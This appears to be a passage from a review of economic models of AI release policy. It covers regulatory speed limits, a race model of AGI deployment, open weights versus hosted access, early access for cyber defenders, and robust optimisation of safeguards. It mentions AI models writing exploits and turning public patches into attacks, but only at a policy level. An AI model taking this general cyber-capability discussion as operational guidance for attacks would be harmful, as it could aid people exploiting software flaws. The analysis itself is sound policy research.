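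A regulator may also be tempted to change its own rules later. If it promised a subsidy to developers that reached the limit, it would later want to cancel the subsidy, because the payment encourages developers with bad private news to continue. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator has no better alternative at any later point, whatever has happened by then. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many possible scales, the plain speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also has the best worst case. The limit at each date is what the regulator would choose on that date, so it has no reason to change the limit later. The proof assumes that the regulator keeps caring about society's welfare, and it does not rule out changes caused by lobbying.

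Slower expansion also gives engineers time to build safeguards. The result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe over time, at a rate that falls as its scale grows. A regulator should then set a stricter limit if it expects engineers to use the delay well.

For AI releases, the weakest assumption may be that scale is adjustable. A regulator can limit how many people use a hosted model, but published weights become available to everyone in one step. If the regulator in the example could only allow or forbid publication, it would do best to allow it immediately, for an expected value of 0.475, compared with 0.39 for waiting a period and 0.53 for the 62% limit. For hosted access, the assumption that scale can never fall is too pessimistic, so a regulator that can order a withdrawal could allow faster growth. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone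 would monitor and enforce them.

### Patches, pivots and silence

A regulator that adjusts its limits needs current information, but developers decide when to release it for their own reasons. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that times its product updates purely for profit. The firm privately observes a randomly drifting measure of its technical quality and reputation. It can reset this measure with a *patch*, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or with a *pivot*, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse.

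The firm's best policy is a "release ladder", in which the firm does nothing while the measure stays within a band, patches when it falls to the bottom of the band, and pivots when it rises to the top. Because each update has a fixed cost, the firm lets small problems accumulate until they justify a patch. Recourse may therefore come later than in the two-stage program. The firm also responds only to its own position, so harm to outsiders that doesn't hurt its quality or reputation won't trigger a patch.

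The firm also controls how often it publishes performance and safety results. In Buhai's model, it announces a short pause in publication around each trigger point and then acts. The pause is harmless in the model because everyone expects it and no outsider is at risk. A safety regulator, however, would stop receiving results just before the step that is hardest to reverse. Rules for conditional approval should therefore give the regulator direct access to test results, so that it doesn't depend on what the firm publishes.

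Debt doesn't change the timing of patches, provided that a new owner could easily undo them after a takeover, but it can distort the timing of pivots by up to the expected cost of undoing one. If this is right, a regulator worried about financial pressure on developers should pay more attention to their major releases than to routine updates. Buhai proposes checking these predictions against companies' release notes and evaluation reports.

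### The race to be first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. The prize is worth V. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D, whoever was responsible. If S is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second, the expected payoffs are:

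Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each rival wants to go first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected cost of the catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out, and each wants to go first once V reaches I/[(1 − 2S)π]. The size of the catastrophe has no effect on this threshold. For example, with I = 10, π = 80% and S = 0, the thresholds are:

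| Value of the prize at which... | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Each rival would rather lead than follow | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader breaks even | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| The two rivals together break even | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". Within it, each rival expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose even more by coming second. The region widens as the catastrophe becomes more severe.

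The race gets worse when a developer believes it is safer than its rival. If D is 100 and the developer thinks it has an 80% chance of success and its rival only 70%, the developer's threshold falls from 12.5 to zero. It would deploy even for a worthless prize, to keep the rival from going first.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one rival holds back, the other will deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of success. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, so a rival that deployed later would be safer. If its chance of success were 85%, the threshold for going first would rise to 18.75 with D at 100 and to 25 with D at 200, so the size of the catastrophe would deter the rivals.

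Rivals in the suicide region can also hold back if they trust each other. If one were certain the other would never deploy, it would not deploy either, because it would expect a loss from deploying. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes players before a race starts, and that once a race is under way, each player assumes the other will accelerate. The two models differ mainly in what they assume rivals expect of each other, and treaties and inspections could change those expectations.

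Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future research. The two-period release example gives a rough idea of that value. A developer that risks losing only its market prefers waiting to publishing as long as the chance of a rival stepping in is below 41%. If it would also suffer all the harm from a rival's equally dangerous model, it prefers waiting only when that chance is below about 15%. Waiting can therefore still be worthwhile when harm is shared, but a much smaller chance of a rival stepping in is enough to make publishing better.

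The value of second place matters even more. Tan assumes it is almost worthless, which may be true of a technology that brings lasting dominance, but the assumption poorly describes the current market, in which several companies sell comparable models. If the follower could expect 45% of the prize, the threshold for going first would be 125, well above the 62.5 at which both rivals together break even with D at 100. Agreements to share the winnings would have a similar effect, but in this example they would have to give the follower at least 40%.

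Tan also considers making the leader alone liable. In the formula, the leader would have to pay 2D, or 200 here, if its deployment caused a catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much if D were the cost of global ruin. Tan's description of the policy differs slightly from the formula. The leader would post a deposit and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe followed. Because that loss would be certain, a deposit of 40 would be enough. This version is more practical, but it requires an inspector who can tell whether a system is safe.

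Inspections could calm a race in its early stages by showing each side that the other is years away from deploying. Tan warns that inspections near the end could have the opposite effect, because a side that sees it is about to lose may rush to deploy an unsafe system. The main result of a preregistered experiment, given in its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), suggests that this worry is realistic.

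The models of test releases and speed limits each include only one developer, so they don't show what happens when a rule binds one developer but not another. In the release example, a rule that makes a developer wait instead of publishing is worth 0.35 to society if its rivals wait too. If a rival publishes an equally risky model in the meantime, the rule achieves nothing. If the rival's model has a 25% chance of being harmful instead of 15%, society ends up 1.00 worse off than if the first developer had published and kept the rival out.

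## Calibrated models of open weights and early access for defenders

A rule that limits how widely a developer releases a model is usually meant to slow down people who would misuse it. If the model is good at finding security flaws, the rule also slows down the people who would fix those flaws. Two papers from July 2026 model and quantify this tradeoff. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four release policies, including publishing the weights. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) calculates how long a developer should let defenders use a new model before everyone else gets it.

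### Substitutes for a withheld model

Commey's first policy is controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model and can monitor users or withdraw the model. The second is a *defender-first window*, in which selected defenders have the model before the developer publishes its weights. In the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions.

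If the developer withholds the model, some people will get something similar elsewhere. A state agency or a criminal gang might steal the weights, train a model on the hosted model's outputs, buy access through an intermediary, or download a foreign model. A small water company or a volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these options. Commey therefore gives the two groups separate *acquisition rates*, λ_S for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for defenders. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average for a substitute, and its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt).

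Publishing the weights gives the model to adversaries and defenders at the same time. After t years, publication has added an average of q × e^(−λt) to what a group could otherwise do, where q is the model's usefulness to that group and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise find a substitute. If q is 1 for both groups, λ_S is 0.2 and λ_D is 1.5, publication has added 0.82 to the adversaries' abilities after one year but only 0.22 to the defenders', because most defenders would have found a substitute by then. If adversaries find substitutes faster and the model is equally useful to both groups, publication helps defenders more. Greater usefulness for attack can reverse this. With λ_S at 2, λ_D at 0.5, and a q of 5 for adversaries and 1 for defenders, publication has added 0.68 to the adversaries' abilities and 0.61 to the defenders' after one year.

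Commey treats opportunists separately. These are people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not look for a substitute, so their misuse begins when the developer publishes. Publication also brings a *one-time loss*, I, the expected loss from harm that nobody can undo once copies are out. It plays a similar role to the high recourse cost of open weights in the safeguard example, except that it is incurred once and does not depend on how many safeguards turn out to be missing.

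### When open weights beat control

In the simplest version of the model, harm rises in proportion to capability. Let a be the harm per year that sophisticated adversaries do once they have the model or a substitute, and let ρ be the discount rate. Publication adds this harm only for as long as they would otherwise have had no substitute. Adding up a × e^(−λ_S t) over all future years, discounted at ρ, gives:

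extra harm from sophisticated adversaries = a/(λ_S + ρ)

Let G be the present value of everything else that publication changes. It includes wider benefits and better defence, minus opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss. Publishing is better than control when G is larger than a/(λ_S + ρ), which means when λ_S is above:

λ_S* = a/G − ρ

Commey writes the threshold in a different but equivalent form. If a is 1, ρ is 0.35 and G is 1, the threshold is 0.65, so the developer should publish if sophisticated adversaries would find a substitute within about 18 months on average. If the one-time loss were larger by 0.5, G would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would rise to 1.65. The developer should then publish only if the adversaries would find a substitute within about seven months on average.

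There may be no threshold. If G is negative, perhaps because opportunistic misuse is severe, control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. If G is above a/ρ (2.86 here), publishing is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute.

If a state already has an equivalent model, publishing adds no harm from that state, and only G matters in its case. Withholding the model may still prevent other misuse, so "our enemies have it already" is a good argument for publishing only if those enemies account for most of the expected harm.

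### The chance that defenders finish first

During a defender-first window, the selected defenders race to put protection in place. Suppose they do so at a rate of μ per year, and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ. The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(μ+λ)t). Multiplying this by μ and adding it up over a window of τ years gives the chance that the defenders finish before both the adversaries and the end of the window:

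μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the defenders' chance of winning if the window never closed, and the second is the chance that someone finishes before it closes. With μ = 0.5, λ = 4 and a window of one year, the first factor is 1/9 and the second is 98.9%, so the defenders have an 11% chance of winning. Extending the window would hardly help, because their chance cannot exceed 1/9.

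The table applies the formula to three cases. The second uses Commey's baseline rates, and the third keeps the baseline rate for defenders but gives adversaries an average wait of five and a half months.

| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Two-week window | Six-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 months | 2% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
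| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 9% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 9% | 48% | 53% | 53% |

At these rates, two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3, is too short for most defenders. But the formula assumes that defenders who are still working have the same chance of finishing each week, including the first. In practice, two weeks may be enough for an organisation that can install patches automatically but not for one that needs a month to approve any change.

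The five and a half months in the last row is the midpoint of an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gets a similar figure for GLM-5.3. Using an open model in place of a closed one is also getting cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

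Commey cautions that this lag is not the same as λ_S. A state could steal a model before any open equivalent appeared, while a small gang might need months to make use of one it had downloaded. If a substitute were certain to arrive after exactly five and a half months, defenders working at the baseline rate would have a 68% chance of finishing first, compared with 53% in the table. The table's figure is lower because it includes the possibility that adversaries get a substitute in the first few weeks. An open substitute also raises λ_D, since defenders can download it too.

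### Commey's baseline and its bounds

For the full comparison, Commey assumes that harm rises more steeply as the adversaries' advantage over defenders grows, and uses a discount rate of 35% a year. The table gives the other main assumptions and each policy's welfare. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data, so only the ranking of the policies is meaningful.

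| Policy | Benefits per year | Opportunistic misuse per year | One-time loss | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded weights | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.025, then 0.236 | 0.38, on publication | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded weights at once | 0.34 | 0.236 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted weights at once | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

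The best window lasts 1.72 years, within the two-year maximum that Commey allowed. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation. It is much longer than defenders need to deploy protection, which takes them less than five months on average. The window is so long mainly because it also postpones opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss.

The window's advantage over publishing at once depends on discounting. At 35% a year, postponing the one-time loss by 1.72 years cuts its present value from 0.38 to 0.21. That saving of 0.17 is nearly four times the window's lead of 0.045. If a developer did not discount the irreversible loss, and Commey's other numbers stayed the same, immediate safeguarded release would be better than any window, because the loss would be the same either way and the benefits would come sooner.

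The early-access window also loses its advantage if adversaries are a little faster. With everything else at the baseline, a window is better than immediate safeguarded release only if adversaries wait longer than about nine months on average. AISI's figure for the lag is four to seven months, so immediate safeguarded release would be better if the lag were a fair measure of the wait. Even at the baseline rates, a window shorter than about three and a half months does slightly worse than no window, because defenders rarely finish in time and the public loses some benefits.

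A developer could also build better safeguards instead of waiting. In the baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. If they deterred about 68%, immediate release would do as well as the best window. Better safeguards therefore partly substitute for a longer delay in this model, and a developer that can improve its safeguards quickly has less reason to wait.

Commey varied thirteen inputs together across 2,048 combinations to test how much the ranking depends on them. Safeguarded weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares count combinations within ranges that Commey chose. They are not the probabilities that each option is best, because nothing suggests that the combinations are equally likely in the real world.

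The shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with the widest, where safeguarded weights are barely ahead at 33.4%. The share for minimally restricted weights rises from 0.5% to 10.6% over the same change. The shares also depend on which inputs are varied. An earlier draft varied eleven inputs instead of thirteen, and with its widest ranges, minimally restricted weights were best in 16.6% of combinations.

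Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. That share falls from 25.3% to 12.9% as adversaries go from the slowest quarter to the fastest. Raising the benefits of wider access has a larger effect, cutting the share from 31.5% to 6.5%. So people who focus on whether rivals will catch up when they debate release may be neglecting the model's ordinary benefits, which matter at least as much here.

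Having the weights also doesn't guarantee being able to use them. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommended at least 64 AI accelerators for running its Kimi K3 model, far more than a small hospital would have. Commey added separate delays between publication and effective use. With these delays and the baseline values, immediate safeguarded release beats the window only if defenders start using the weights effectively before sophisticated adversaries do.

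### When removable safeguards are worth including

In the safeguard example, a developer should build no safeguards for open weights if a twentieth or less of their effect survives. Commey's model gives a reason to think more may survive in practice. A skilled attacker can remove the safeguards entirely, but an opportunist may not bother, so the share that survives is an average over different kinds of users.

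Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. Let δ be the share of opportunistic misuse that they deter, m the yearly harm from that misuse without them, F the yearly harm from slowing down defenders, and B the other benefits lost per year. If ΔI is the amount by which safeguards reduce the one-time loss, they are worth including when:

(δm − F − B)/ρ + ΔI > 0

At the baseline, safeguards prevent 0.384 of misuse a year. Subtracting 0.078 for weaker defence and 0.06 for other lost benefits leaves a net gain of 0.246 a year, or 0.70 in present value. The smaller one-time loss adds another 0.14. Safeguards would still be worth including if they deterred only 14% of opportunistic misuse instead of 62%.

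This result depends on whether opportunists have an easy alternative. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. Safeguards on a second model of similar ability would deter few people who knew about the first. But publishing the second model would cause little new misuse, so m would be small whether or not it had safeguards. If m were below about 0.14 (the baseline is 0.62), leaving the safeguards out would be the better choice under the formula.

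That conclusion makes sense for one developer but is harder to accept if all developers follow it, because each could cite the others' unprotected models as a reason not to protect its own. Commey's model takes the supply of substitutes as given, so it does not cover what happens when every developer reasons this way.

### The race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues look more closely at what defenders do with their head start. In their game, a developer first chooses how many weeks to keep its new model from the adversary. It can release the model to everyone immediately, give the defender early access, or withhold it from both sides for all 48 weeks.

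The defender and the adversary then compete over one or more software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The adversary must find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each side attempts one step a week, and the quality of its AI model determines the chance of success. Once the adversary has an exploit, it can attack every week. A shipped patch reaches about 11% of users per week, so full coverage takes nine weeks regardless of which AI the defender has.

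Each side can see the other's progress and plays as well as possible, and the adversary cares only about doing damage. The calculation works backwards from the last week to find what each side should do. The developer then picks the window with the best result for defenders after subtracting a penalty for each week of delay.

Landolt and colleagues estimated the weekly chances of success by having GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read the same benchmark results and estimated the chances for five AI models. The panel's estimated chance of writing an exploit in a given week was 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Claude Mythos Preview. The estimated chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24% to 31%.

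A step with a weekly chance κ of being completed takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the panel's estimates imply how long each side needs for a single flaw. The table assumes that the adversary finds the flaw on its own, without using the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Adversary's exploit is ready | Defender's patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
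| The defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get the new model, the adversary's lead grows from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1, partly because the defender has more steps to complete and partly because this model improved most at attack. If only the defender gets it, the defender finishes first by about 1.5 weeks.

The full game gives similar results. As both sides move together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare hardly changes. When there are two flaws to fix, the best policy for releasing Mythos Preview is an early-access window for defenders of 24 weekly rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, this cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a wholly unpatched flaw.

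The developer stops at 24 weeks because more time would add little. Keeping the adversary a generation behind is worth at most about 3.75, and a 24-week window provides 3.48 of that. Each week of delay subtracts 0.05 from the developer's payoff, for a total of 1.20. A developer that bears little of the damage itself might give the defenders' gain less than about a third of its full weight, and it would then prefer immediate release to this window.

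### How robust early access is

Landolt and colleagues tested the result by redrawing the capability estimates 150 times for each of four successive model upgrades, using the panel's disagreement to measure uncertainty. Early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the lowest figure for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and the highest for the step to Mythos Preview. These tests used a scenario with only one flaw to fix, in which the median window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks instead of 24.

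The percentages overstate how certain the conclusion is. Five roles played by one language model are likely to share its mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the real uncertainty. The draws also did not vary the structure of the game or the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost, and they chose 0.05 from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. Early access remained worthwhile at the other costs they examined, but the window shrank as the cost rose. The finding that defenders should get access first is therefore better supported than the 168-day window.

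The panel gave an adversary with Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of turning a patch into an exploit, which looks too low. That rate implies more than three weeks of work on average, but Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that the time has fallen to hours. They report that their results are not sensitive to this rate, perhaps because the panel rated writing an exploit from scratch as about equally easy, so the adversary in the game gains little from having the patch.

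The game also assumes that the adversary can study a patch only after the defender ships it, but open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser during this interval. The model worked backwards from the published fixes, and a working attack cost about $1,000 in computing. An early-access programme that produces many fixes could therefore help attackers too, unless maintainers also shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it.

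### Why the two models disagree about long windows

Landolt and colleagues assume that the adversary stays exactly one generation behind until the window closes, so nobody steals the model and no rival publishes an equivalent, however long the developer waits. Each extra week is worth less only because the defender has already done most of the useful work. In Commey's model, adversaries can find a substitute at any time, which ends the defenders' advantage. If the head start were the only benefit of waiting, the best window length would shrink towards zero as substitution became faster.

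The published windows, 1.72 years in Commey's model and less than six months in Landolt and colleagues', only seem to contradict this. Most of Commey's window serves to delay misuse and the one-time loss, which the other model doesn't include, and has little to do with the defenders' race.

Substitution would make the 168-day (24-week) window less valuable. If adversaries find substitutes at a constant rate, taking about 24 weeks on average, the defenders' advantage has only a 37% chance of lasting the full window and lasts 15 weeks on average. The developer would still bear the losses from 24 weeks of delay.

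Events in 2026 showed how quickly the assumption can fail. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*), so a 168-day window would have closed on 22 September. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that that model too could build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai had itself warned about the model's hacking ability. An adversary would have had a comparable model more than three weeks before the window closed.

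A developer could end the window when a substitute appears, since further delay would then mostly hold back people who don't use the substitute. But the developer would first need to check that defenders had finished their most urgent work. If they hadn't, releasing a second capable model to the public could still make things worse, particularly if it were better at attack than the first.

### A release plan without recourse

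In both models, the developer fixes its policy in a first-stage decision and has no recourse. Before the race begins, Landolt and colleagues' developer commits to the number of weeks and cannot change it once the race is under way. Commey's developer publishes the weights when the window closes, whatever has happened by then. In the patch race, only the defender and the adversary can react to events.

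Commey's practical advice is more flexible than the model. Commey recommends tying the end of a window to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, and naming in advance the events that would reopen the decision. These include new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and defenders failing to deploy what they promised.

A small change to Commey's baseline shows how much such flexibility could add. Suppose opportunistic misuse will be either 0.20 or 1.04 a year, with equal probability, which keeps the average at 0.62. A developer with a fixed plan still has an expected welfare of −1.067 from its 1.72-year window. If it learns the severity before the window closes, it can publish in the mild case and keep the model with its partners in the severe case. Even if each further year with the partners lowers welfare as much as a year of the window, expected welfare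 rises by about 0.15, to about −0.92. That gain is more than three times the window's original advantage over immediate release.

Because the selected partners are not opportunists, the developer would have to learn how opportunists behave from what people did with other companies' open models. Those models may differ in exactly the abilities that worry the developer.

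## Safety guarantees when the probabilities are unknown

To minimise expected cost, a developer needs a probability for every scenario, and nobody has reliable probabilities for the misuse of a new AI model. The developer may also care more about a rare disaster than its contribution to expected cost reflects. Operations researchers have other criteria for such cases, and these can give very different answers. In the safeguard example, where a model needs between 0 and 100 units of safeguarding, minimising expected cost meant building 20 units before a partner release, 50 before a hosted one and 95 before publishing the weights.

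### Limiting the chance of a shortfall

A *chance constraint* sets a maximum probability for a bad outcome. Suppose a regulator requires a 95% chance that the safeguards built before release will be enough. The developer must then build 95 units in every tier, because the requirement doesn't depend on the recourse cost q. Its expected cost rises from 60 to about 95 for partners and from 75 to 95.25 for hosted access, and stays at 97.5 for open weights. Publishing the weights then costs 2.25 more than hosting, instead of 22.5. Although the requirement is meant to make releases safer, it removes most of the developer's incentive to keep the model where it can still correct it.

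Minimising expected cost leads to 95% only when q is 20, so whoever sets the constraint is treating each missing unit as if it cost 20. In this example, a cost of 20 is right for open weights but ten times too high for hosted access.

A better constraint would limit the harm left after recourse, because it would take into account the developer's ability to fix things later. Suppose the developer needs a 95% chance of keeping its correction costs to 50 or less. It must then build at least 95 − 50/q units, which is 55 for partners, 70 for hosted access and 92.5 for open weights. Its cheapest plan for open weights, 95 units, already meets this constraint.

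Neither version accounts for how bad the remaining 5% of scenarios are. If those scenarios needed 1,000 units instead of 95 to 100, the amount each constraint requires would not change.

### Averaging the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst scenarios, for example the worst 10%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a way to minimise it for investment portfolios and pointed out that it also works outside finance. For an uncertain cost X, the average of the worst 10% is the lowest value, over all thresholds η, of:

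η + E[max(X − η, 0)]/0.1

The best η is the cost that separates the worst 10% of scenarios from the rest. In the safeguard example, a developer that builds fewer than 90 units has a shortfall in all of the worst 10%, so one more unit costs 1 and saves q in each of them. It should therefore build at least 90. From there on, the threshold is s, and the average cost of the worst 10% is:

s + q(100 − s)²/20

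This is the formula for expected cost with a recourse cost ten times as high. The best amount is therefore 100 − 10/q, which is 92 units for partners, 95 for hosted access and 99.5 for open weights.

For hosted access, building 95 units instead of 50 cuts the average cost in the worst 10% of scenarios from 140 to 97.5, but raises the overall average from 75 to 95.25. Few developers would want to ignore the other 90% of scenarios. A developer that gave the worst-10% average a weight of one fifth and the overall average four fifths would build 62.5 units before a hosted release.

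CVaR also handles several releases together better than a chance constraint does. Suppose a company has two models, each with an independent 4% chance of doing harm of 100. Each model passes a test that requires a 95% chance of no harm, but the pair fails because the chance that at least one does harm is 7.8%. A company could get any number of such models through the test by assessing them one at a time. CVaR, here the average harm in the worst 5% of cases, is 80 for each model and about 103 for the pair. The combined CVaR never exceeds the sum of the separate ones, so adding up separate assessments can't understate the total risk. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) calls CVaR "coherent", a term that includes this property.

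A developer still needs to know the probabilities to calculate CVaR, especially those of the most extreme scenarios.

### Planning for the worst distribution

*Distributionally robust optimisation* replaces the single probability distribution with a set of plausible ones, called an *ambiguity set*. The planner chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost across the set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes a common kind of ambiguity set, containing every distribution whose mean, variance or other averages satisfy given conditions.

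Herbert Scarf solved the newspaper seller's problem this way in 1958, assuming that she knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, give a version of his rule with separate costs for ordering, storing and running out. With the safeguard example's costs, it becomes:

s = μ + (σ/2) × (√(q − 1) − 1/√(q − 1))

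The mean of D is 50 and its standard deviation is about 28.9. The rule gives 50 units for hosted access, as before, but about 110 for open weights. This exceeds the maximum possible need of 100 because the rule uses only the mean and variance. It therefore also protects the developer against a model that needs 43 units with probability 95% and 176 units with probability 5%, which would have the same mean and variance. If we add the maximum back, the worst case is a model that needs 33 units with probability 75% and 100 with probability 25%. Each unit from the 34th to the 100th then saves 20 × 25% = 5 on average and costs 1, so the developer should build all 100.

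For partners, the formula gives 28 units, but it relies on a distribution that includes negative needs. Once the developer rules those out, it should build nothing in advance, because the need might be zero a quarter of the time and 67 otherwise. An early unit would then cost 1 and save only 1.25 × 75%, or about 0.94, on average.

The order quantity from Scarf's rule is also optimal for a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a smooth distribution that looks like a bell curve but gives extreme values much more probability. Critics call the rule too conservative because its worst case has only two possible outcomes, which looks artificial. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) reply in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* that the order quantity is what matters in practice. So 110 units is a reasonable amount for a developer that takes extreme values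 seriously.

Planning for the worst case can also mean spending a lot to guard against an unlikely distribution. Zhu and colleagues instead minimise *regret*, defined here as the ratio of a decision's cost to the lowest cost the planner could have achieved by knowing the distribution. Suppose the developer knows only that the mean is 50 and the range is 0 to 100. If it builds 50 units for hosted access, its cost will be at most 12.5% higher than it would have been with full knowledge. For open weights, its best choice is to build 91 units, and its cost could be up to 82% higher.

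| Criterion | Partners | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| 95% chance of no shortfall | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 95% chance of a correction bill of 50 or less | 55 | 70 | 95 |
| Lowest average cost in the worst 10% | 92 | 95 | 99.5 |
| Lowest worst-case expected cost, mean and variance known | 0 | 50 | 110 |
| The same, with a known maximum of 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
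| Lowest worst-case regret, mean and range known | 23 | 50 | 91 |

The criteria give nearly the same results for open weights and differ most for partner releases. A developer planning to publish weights therefore doesn't need to decide which criterion is right, provided its safeguards will still work after release. For a partner release, the choice of criterion matters more than any plausible error in q.

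Not knowing the distribution can leave the recommended number of units unchanged or even lower it. The hosted figure stays at 50 in the last three rows because, with q at 2, a missing unit and a surplus unit are equally costly. If q were 4, minimising expected cost would mean building 75 units, while Scarf's rule would give only 67.

Another kind of ambiguity set contains every distribution close to a best guess. According to *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019), sets based only on the Wasserstein metric, a common measure of distance between distributions, can lead to excessively costly decisions. The metric is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the true distribution may be up to 2 units away from the developer's guess, and the developer knows of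 no maximum need. The error can then add up to 2 units to the expected shortfall, however many units the developer has built. The best number of units stays the same in every tier, but the worst-case expected cost rises by 2q, which is 2.5 for partners, 4 for hosted access and 40 for open weights. Publishing the weights then costs 58.5 more than hosting. This kind of uncertainty is therefore a reason to choose a different tier, but not to build more safeguards.

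The size of the set may depend on the release. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) studies such problems. A developer knows less about how people will use open weights than hosted ones, so it should probably allow for a larger error with open weights. If it allowed for an error of 10 units with open weights and 2 with hosting, publishing would cost 218.5 more.

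### Losses without a limit

All these figures are finite because the example has a maximum need or a finite variance. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, examined what happens without such limits. He asked how much people today should give up for one more unit of consumption in the distant future. The poorer future people are, the more that unit is worth to them. With relative risk aversion of 2, it is worth four times as much to people who consume half as much.

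If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for errors in the estimate turns the normal distribution into a Student-t. The probability of a disaster then shrinks only as a power of its size, while the value of extra consumption in that disaster grows exponentially. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value is infinite. More observations make extreme outcomes less likely, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of observations.

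Weitzman then removes the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If society values its survival at 100 times its yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level; at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. By his *dismal theorem*, the expected value grows without limit as society values its survival more highly, however much evidence people have. The result of a cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend mainly on how much society values its survival, which nobody knows. Cutting off the most extreme scenarios doesn't help much, because the result then depends on where the cut-off is set.

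For a simpler version of the problem, suppose in the safeguard example that the chance of a model needing more than x units is 50/x for any x above 50. The chance of needing more than 1,000 units is then 5%, and the expected shortfall is infinite however many units the developer builds. A chance constraint still works, and requires 1,000 units in every tier, but only because it ignores how large the shortfall is when a model needs more than that.

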